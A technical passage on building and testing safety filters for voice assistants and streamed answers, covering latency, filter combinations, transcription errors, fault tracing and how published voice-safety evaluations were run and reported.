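| Audio-based filter from Ranjan and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.12 seconds | 4% to 11% |
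| Small recogniser, then a text classifier (estimate from Ranjan and colleagues) | 0.23 to 0.32 seconds | 21% to 29% |
| AudioGuard, from Kang and colleagues | 1.42 seconds | 131% |

A product can hide some of this delay by starting the check while the person is still speaking. AudioGuard's two filters run at the same time, so the system waits only for the slower one. An operator that needs only one filter, for example to screen voices before cloning them, can switch the other off.

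A filter can be fast on average and still have some slow checks. The version of *Reflex-Guard* that averaged 53 milliseconds took at least 326 milliseconds in 1% of cases. If slow checks occur independently, a conversation with 30 checks has about a 26% chance of including at least one.

### Checking an answer while the model is producing it

Waiting for a complete answer before checking it would cause long pauses, so many products check answers in parts. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to do this. In the default mode, the service holds back each part until the filter has checked it. The other mode adds no delay because the service sends each part immediately and checks it in the background, but the user may receive harmful text before the filter blocks the rest.

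Bedrock checks a streamed answer every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). A larger interval means fewer checks but longer waits between parts of the answer.

Harmful answers are easier to stop in time when they are spoken, because a model can write words much faster than a voice can say them. OpenAI's developer tools check the transcript of the answer every 100 characters and again at the end. At an ordinary pace, 100 characters take roughly seven seconds to say, so the filter can often stop a harmful sentence before the user hears it.

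Developers can choose to check only the finished transcript. But if the user interrupts the assistant, the tools don't keep a final transcript of the reply, so a filter that waits for one might never check what the user has already heard.

Incomplete answers are also harder to judge. "The best way to hurt someone" sounds dangerous until the sentence continues with "is to ignore them". *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) reports that filters trained on complete answers do worse on partial ones. The paper's own filter was instead trained on 29,000 question-and-answer pairs with labels showing where the harm occurred. This filter had a macro F1 score above 0.95 after reading an average of 18% of each answer, about as good as one that reads the whole answer.

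*SentGuard* (2026) checks answers at the end of each sentence. On five test sets, it first judged an answer unsafe after checking an average of 5% to 27% of the text. The percentages vary mainly because the answers differed in length. The reported savings imply that the filter usually needed about 16 to 23 tokens, or roughly one sentence.

These results suggest that many harmful answers can be detected early, perhaps because the model begins by agreeing to the request. Both papers tested written answers, so they don't show how well early detection works when the transcript contains errors.

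Checking more often also creates more chances for a false alarm, as does checking a long input in pieces. The increase is probably smaller than it would be if the filter's mistakes were independent, because a filter that judges one part of an answer correctly is likely to judge the next part correctly too.

### What does a second filter add?

Here is an invented example. One filter has a false negative rate (FNR) of 22% and a false positive rate (FPR) of 2.4%, as in the earlier example of 10,000 voice clips. A second filter has an FNR of 30% and an FPR of 2%. The product blocks a clip if either filter flags it, so a harmful clip gets through only if both miss it:

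combined FNR = FNR of the first filter × share of its misses that the second also misses

If the filters' mistakes are independent, the second misses 30% of the clips that the first missed, so the combined FNR is 0.22 × 0.30 = 6.6%. A harmless clip gets through only if neither filter flags it, so the combined FPR is 1 − (0.976 × 0.98), or about 4.4%.

If the second filter misses every clip that the first misses, the combined FNR stays at 22%, and the second filter can only add false alarms.

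| Arrangement | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 22% | 2.4% |
| Second filter alone | 30% | 2% |
| Either can block, independent mistakes | 6.6% | 4.4% |
| Either can block, second misses everything the first misses | 22% | 2.4% to 4.4% |
| Both must flag, independent mistakes | 45.4% | 0.05% |

With 100 harmful clips among the 10,000, independent filters would cut the misses from 22 to about 7. They would also raise false alarms from about 240 to about 430, which lowers precision from 25% to 18%. If human reviewers check every flag, they would review about 210 more clips to catch 15 more harmful ones.

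Two filters that read the same transcript are unlikely to make independent mistakes. In the earlier example, the recogniser garbled the deciding words in 20 of the 100 harmful clips, and the first filter missed 14 of those. If the recogniser has turned "knife" into "wife", a second text classifier has no more evidence of the threat than the first.

Suppose the second filter misses the same 14 clips, and its other 16 misses are spread independently over the 80 intact clips. The first filter missed 8 of the intact clips, so both would miss only about 1.6 of them. The combined FNR would be 15.6%, more than twice the 6.6% expected if all their misses were independent. If the two classifiers were also trained on similar data, they would probably share more of their other misses, bringing the rate closer to 22%.

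A filter that runs directly on the audio doesn't depend on the transcript, so its mistakes may overlap less with those of a transcript-based filter. If one filter is good at detecting threatening words and the other a threatening tone, their mistakes could overlap even less than if they were independent. But the two filters can still share errors. Heavy noise may cause both to fail, and Roblox trained its audio model largely on labels made from transcripts, so transcription errors could carry over.

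### Arguments for early, late and combined filters

An early filter checks the input before later steps can remove evidence or add misleading text. In experiments, TikTok's moderation model did better on sexual content with sound than with a transcript, though some of that gain came from further training, and retrieved documents made several filters miss more harmful questions. The strongest objection to early filtering is that it can't judge an answer that doesn't exist yet. This matters most when retrieval supplies dangerous details. One model's answers to the same questions became far more harmful when it did.

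Stopping a request early also avoids the processing in later steps. This is design reasoning, and the saving is usually small. If 1% of requests are harmful, the filter must check every request to avoid at most about 1% of the later processing, not counting what it saves by blocking harmless requests by mistake.

The argument for checking the answer also rests mostly on design reasoning. A filter there can catch harm in what the user receives, whatever went wrong earlier. But it does nothing about abuse between people, and in a live conversation the user may hear part of a harmful answer before the filter stops it. The streaming studies partly address the second problem by measuring how early a filter can decide, but they cover only text.

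Combining filters at different positions makes sense because each position misses different things. However, their false alarms add up, and filters that rely on the same upstream component share its errors. The size of these effects depends on how much the filters' misses overlap. OpenAI and Amazon do not report this overlap in their documents, so outsiders can't tell how much each of their filters contributes.

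A filter that receives several signals may not use them well. *LALM-as-a-Judge* compared models that judge the safety of spoken dialogues and concluded that the important difference between them was how much weight they gave to the words and to the sound. Separate filters with explicit rules, like AudioGuard's, make that weighting visible.

For voice chat between people, filtering the raw audio is a sensible place to start. The operator of a voice assistant has more reason to check both the user's words and the assistant's answer. If the operator can add another filter, one that runs on the audio will probably catch more than another classifier that runs on the same transcript. In a product with retrieval, checking the question without the retrieved text keeps that text from affecting the result, but the answer still needs its own check.

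## How should the whole chain be tested?

A recogniser's word error rate (WER) is usually measured on ordinary recordings, and a text classifier's false negative rate (FNR) on clean text. Neither test includes the text the classifier will receive in use, so a chain can perform badly even when both parts scored well.

In *LALM-as-a-Judge*, Ivry and Watanabe had a text-only Llama model rate the safety of dialogues from 0 to 1. Each unsafe dialogue contained one harmful turn at one of five severity levels. With correct transcripts, the average rating at every level was at least 0.457 below the average for safe dialogues. With transcripts from Whisper, the smallest gap was 0.282, even though Whisper got only about 2% of the words in the harmful turns wrong. A smaller version of Whisper made more than twice as many errors, but the smallest gap was almost the same (0.288).

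A few wrong words probably removed the evidence of harm. However, the measure is not a false negative rate, and the gap would also shrink if the model rated safe dialogues more harshly.

Testing only the finished chain shows how often the product fails but not which component to repair. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) argue that compound systems need tests of each component while it works inside the full system.

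### Replacing one output with the correct answer

The main way to locate a fault is to replace one component's output with the correct answer and rerun everything after it. For a voice filter, this takes four steps:

1. People listen to a set of recordings and label each one harmful or harmless.
2. The operator runs the whole chain and calculates its false positive rate (FPR) and FNR.
3. People correct the transcripts, and the operator gives them to the same classifier with the same threshold.
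4. The operator compares the two sets of verdicts, clip by clip.

In the earlier invented example of 10,000 voice clips, the results would be:

| Text given to the classifier | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser's transcripts | 22% | 2.4% |
| Correct transcripts | 10% | 2.0% |
| Change | −12 points | −0.4 points |

Even with a perfect recogniser, this filter would miss 10% of the harmful clips, either because the classifier makes mistakes or because the harm is in the speaker's voice rather than the words.

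Comparing results clip by clip matters because the totals show only the net change. Correct transcripts might fix 15 misses and cause 3 new ones, which the totals would show as 12 fewer misses.

Bell and colleagues used this method when they corrected their transcripts by hand. For images, the substitute is a hand-typed caption. For retrieval, the operator can remove the documents, which is how researchers calculate the flip rate.

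*Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) defines the effect of such a replacement as the error rate before it minus the error rate after it. If a model's output varies from run to run, both rates need to be averages over repeated runs.

Another option, which takes less work, is to sort the chain's existing mistakes by whether the transcript was correct. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* did this for mistakes made by both a speech model and a recogniser followed by a language model. On tasks with several possible answers, such as sorting news by topic, 81% of the shared mistakes occurred despite a correct transcript. On a task that sorted film reviews into positive and negative, 66% of them involved a faulty transcript. Safety filtering may be closer to the second task, since one lost negation can reverse the answer. But a faulty transcript doesn't prove that the recogniser caused the mistake,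 because the classifier might have made the same mistake with a correct transcript.

Results for one classifier may not apply to another, so an operator who changes the classifier should repeat the test. Ivry and Watanabe found large differences between safety judges. Replacing correct transcripts with Whisper's made Gemini 2.5 Flash worse at ranking dialogues by severity when it had only text, but made Qwen2.5-Omni slightly more sensitive to harm when it had both text and audio. In question answering, by contrast, *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades* (2026) found that recognition errors reduced answer quality by similar amounts across several language models.

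### When components interact

A component may be faulty even if replacing its output with a correct one doesn't change the final result. Suppose a classifier reads only the first 500 characters of each transcript, and the threats in a test all come after that point. Correct transcripts would make no difference, even if the speech recogniser had garbled every threat. Its errors would matter only after somebody removed the limit.

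*Verify Claims, Not Scores* (Alzahrani, 2026) found this kind of masking in a program that manages a simulated share portfolio. One component estimates the state of the market, another uses the estimate to generate possible future returns, and a third chooses the investments. The first component recognised crises poorly, but replacing its estimate with the true state had no clear effect on the program's score, which measures returns relative to risk. The score changed by 0.04, with a margin of error of 0.15.

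The second component had discarded most of the information. Even when it received the true state of the market, it reproduced only 29% of the difference in average returns between good markets and crises. A simpler method that resampled past returns reproduced the full difference and raised the score from 0.56 to 0.85. Alzahrani therefore treats the result as unresolved when replacing a component brings no improvement. The study involved no safety filter or language model, so only its reasoning applies to filters.

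Some repairs work only in combination. Suppose the recogniser garbles a new slang name for a drug, and the name is also missing from the classifier's training data. Correcting the transcript or training the classifier on the name doesn't help alone, but doing both does. Testing the chain with neither repair, with each one alone and with both would reveal this.

Errors in the recogniser and the classifier can also cancel out. If the recogniser drops swear words from friendly banter, the classifier can't wrongly flag them. Correct transcripts would then raise the false positive rate by exposing the classifier's tendency to flag friendly swearing.

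Replacing outputs nevertheless worked well in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that follow written directions through a building. When a test tool traced a failure to a component, replacing that component's output with the expected one repaired between 81% and 97% of the failures, depending on the component. The rates were lower for perception, memory and planning than for the final decision, probably because early errors affect more of the later steps.

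### Tracing faults without correct answers

Correcting thousands of transcripts is expensive. SETA avoids this by altering the input in ways that shouldn't change the result, such as adding fog to a photograph, and recording which components change their output. Each component then gets a score:

failure contribution = system failures in which the component's output changed ÷ all system failures

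Chowdhury and D'Souza applied SETA to a railway camera system with one object detector and five image classifiers. They also checked the method on three separate image classifiers whose real accuracy they knew. Its estimates were within two percentage points of the real values, but it identified the wrong classifier as the weakest, where the two lowest real scores were nearly tied at 79.8% and 80.0%.

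A small test of text recognition used altered versions of seven photographs. On average, the recognised text stayed within two character edits of the output for the original photograph in 61% of the altered versions. That tolerance would be too generous for a safety filter, because two edits can turn "knife" into "wife". The method also can't detect a mistake that the recogniser makes every time. It is more useful for finding fragile components than for estimating a false negative rate.

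### Turning written prompts into speech

Many voice tests start from written prompts that a speech generator reads aloud. This is cheap and lets researchers reuse text tests whose correct answers they already know. It also spares people from reading out abuse, one reason Amazon gives for using synthetic speech to test its toxicity detector.

Synthetic voices can be a poor substitute for recordings of people. In *Synthetic Twins*, Tuncer, Türkel and colleagues (2026) made synthetic copies of 507 Turkish recordings and ran speech recognisers on both versions. They calculated how many randomly chosen real recordings would estimate a recogniser's true WER as well as the copies did. The copies in one generator's standard voice did about as well as 9 real recordings. The best copies, which imitated each speaker and the sound of each recording, did as well as 70 to 122 real recordings, depending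 on which recognisers the researchers included.

A more natural synthetic voice doesn't always make a better test. The generator that imitated the speakers most closely also came closest to reproducing which sentences were hard to recognise. But its speech was so easy to recognise that the WER was 10 points too low, and its copies were only as useful as about 3 real recordings. A filter test needs speech that matches real recordings in both WER and which sentences are hard, because the FNR depends on how many words the recogniser gets wrong and on which ones.

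Conversational speech may widen the gap. *VoxMind* (2026) tested a voice assistant on 150 requests, once with synthetic speech and once with recordings of people. The assistant's scores on two measures were lower with the human recordings, falling from 93% to 86% and from 67% to 61%. Sixty of those recordings deliberately included stuttering, hesitation or background noise, so the study doesn't show how large the gap would be for ordinary speech.

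Real recordings are becoming more common in tests. *Talk2Agent* (2026) uses 2,355 of them to compare voice interfaces connected to the same text-based agent. OpenAI's 2026 guide to testing voice agents recommends starting with synthetic speech, then using saved recordings (human ones are strongly preferred), and finally simulating whole conversations. Changing the recording but not the task helps show whether an accent, a microphone or noise caused a failure.

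### How OpenAI tested GPT-4o's voice

To test GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI converted its written safety tests into speech with Voice Engine, its own speech generator. It played the speech to the model and ran a text classifier on transcripts of the answers. It measured the share of answers that were safe and the share of harmless requests that the model did not refuse.

| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
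| Safe answers, main results | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| No needless refusal, main results | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Safe answers, appendix | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| No needless refusal, appendix | 0.89 | 0.91 |

Audio was slightly less safe than text in the main results and slightly safer in the appendix, and OpenAI does not explain the difference. Without the number of prompts or a margin of error, readers can't tell whether either gap is due to chance. Both sets of results suggest that the model's safety training carried over from text to speech, but neither measures the error rate of the moderation classifier that OpenAI runs alongside the model.

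OpenAI also noted that a speech generator may misread the prompt, especially if it contains equations or code, so some apparent failures may come from the generator rather than the model. It added that synthetic prompts may miss the accents, intonation, background noise and cross-talk (overlapping speech) of real use. OpenAI tested accents separately with voices based on 27 English speakers from many countries, and found no difference in safety behaviour. It did not report a similar test for noise or cross-talk.

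### How OpenAI tested GPT-Live

In July 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-Live on both real and synthetic audio. The real audio came from users who had agreed to share their voice conversations. For the synthetic set, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies and converted them to speech. The table compares the main GPT-Live model with the voice model it replaced. Higher scores are better.

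| Category | Real audio, older model | Real audio, GPT-Live | Synthetic audio, older model | Synthetic audio, GPT-Live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

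In tests of emotional reliance, GPT-Live did better than the older model with synthetic audio and worse with real audio. The worse result on real audio was not statistically significant, but a company that ran only the synthetic test would have reported a clear improvement. OpenAI says real conversations are often more ambiguous and have longer histories, and that some users keep pushing for an unsafe answer.

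OpenAI warns that neither set shows how often the model fails in everyday use. It built the real set around cases that the older models had handled badly, and aimed the synthetic set at areas where it expected those models to be weakest. It also did not weight the cases by how common they are.

This selection may exaggerate the improvement too. If a test consists of one model's past mistakes, a second model that is equally good but makes different mistakes will score higher. The published results also leave out needless refusals, so they don't show whether GPT-Live became safer partly by refusing more harmless requests.

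### Grading from transcripts

A test can miss the same errors as the filter it is testing. If a recogniser turns "knife" into "wife" and the filter passes the message, a grader judging the same transcript will record a correct decision.

In the invented example, the filter missed 14 of the 20 harmful clips that the recogniser had garbled and 8 of the other 80. If the grader counts all 20 garbled clips as harmless, it will report an FNR of 10% (8 misses among 80 harmful clips) instead of the true 22%. It will also count 6 false alarms, because the filter caught 6 of the garbled clips.

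Grading with a different speech recogniser from the one being tested helps only when the two make different mistakes, and neither one's transcript preserves a threatening tone. People should therefore listen to at least a sample of the recordings, including some that the filter passed.

OpenAI relied mostly on transcripts to test GPT-4o, but its newer guide warns that checking only transcripts or final responses misses important failures. In the guide's example, a caller corrects the date of a restaurant booking, and the tester checks both the spoken confirmation and the booking itself. The equivalent for a safety filter would be to check that the system stopped a flagged answer before the user heard it.

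### What should a test report contain?

A useful report gives the false positive and false negative rates at a stated threshold, ideally the one the product uses. It also gives the share of harmful items in the test, since precision depends on that share, and explains how the researchers chose the items. AudioSafetyBench, for example, kept only unsafe clips that ordinary transcript moderation had missed, so its scores don't show how well a filter works on typical traffic.

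Ye and colleagues reported sample sizes, the share of violations and confidence intervals for TikTok's tests. But the only performance measure they gave was PR-AUC, so the false positive and false negative rates at any threshold are missing.

Testers should also report results separately for each language and group of speakers. AWS (2023) published some of these results for Amazon's toxicity detector. On recordings of harmless natural speech, the detector was right at least 94% of the time for each of 65 demographic groups, so its FPR was at most 6% in any group.

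The evidence on toxic speech is weaker. It comes from synthetic statements that mention 13 identity groups. AWS reports that, at a threshold of 0.6, the detector labelled at least 61% correctly for every group. The set included harmless statements, and AWS doesn't make clear whether the 61% covers them, so it can't simply be converted into a false negative rate. Because the groups are the people mentioned rather than the speakers, the results also don't show whether the detector misses more abuse from some speakers than from others.

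AWS uses its results to estimate that a harmless speaker has a 23% chance of a false alarm within five turns. A false positive rate of 5% per turn would produce this if the errors are independent, since 1 − 0.95⁵ is about 23%. For a product that acts on single flags, the rate per conversation is a better measure of what users will experience.

Every rate needs a margin of error, even a rate of zero. Suppose a filter raises no false alarms on 300 harmless clips. If its true FPR were 1%, the chance of this result would be:

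0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5%

An FPR of about 1% is therefore still compatible with the test at the 95% confidence level. On a service with a million harmless clips a day, that rate would mean 10,000 false alarms a day. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, the test would need about 3,000 harmless clips with no false alarms.

Test sets often contain fewer harmful clips, so the false negative rate (FNR) is less certain. If a filter misses 10 of 50 harmful clips, its measured FNR is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%. For a group of speakers with only 10 harmful clips, 2 misses give the same 20%, with an interval from about 6% to 51%.

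These calculations assume that the clips are independent. Thirty clips from each of ten speakers provide less information than one clip from each of 300, because a recogniser that makes errors on one person's voice will probably do so repeatedly. Ivry and Watanabe allowed for a similar problem by treating all versions of a dialogue as one unit when calculating confidence intervals. An operator testing a voice system can group clips by speaker in the same way.
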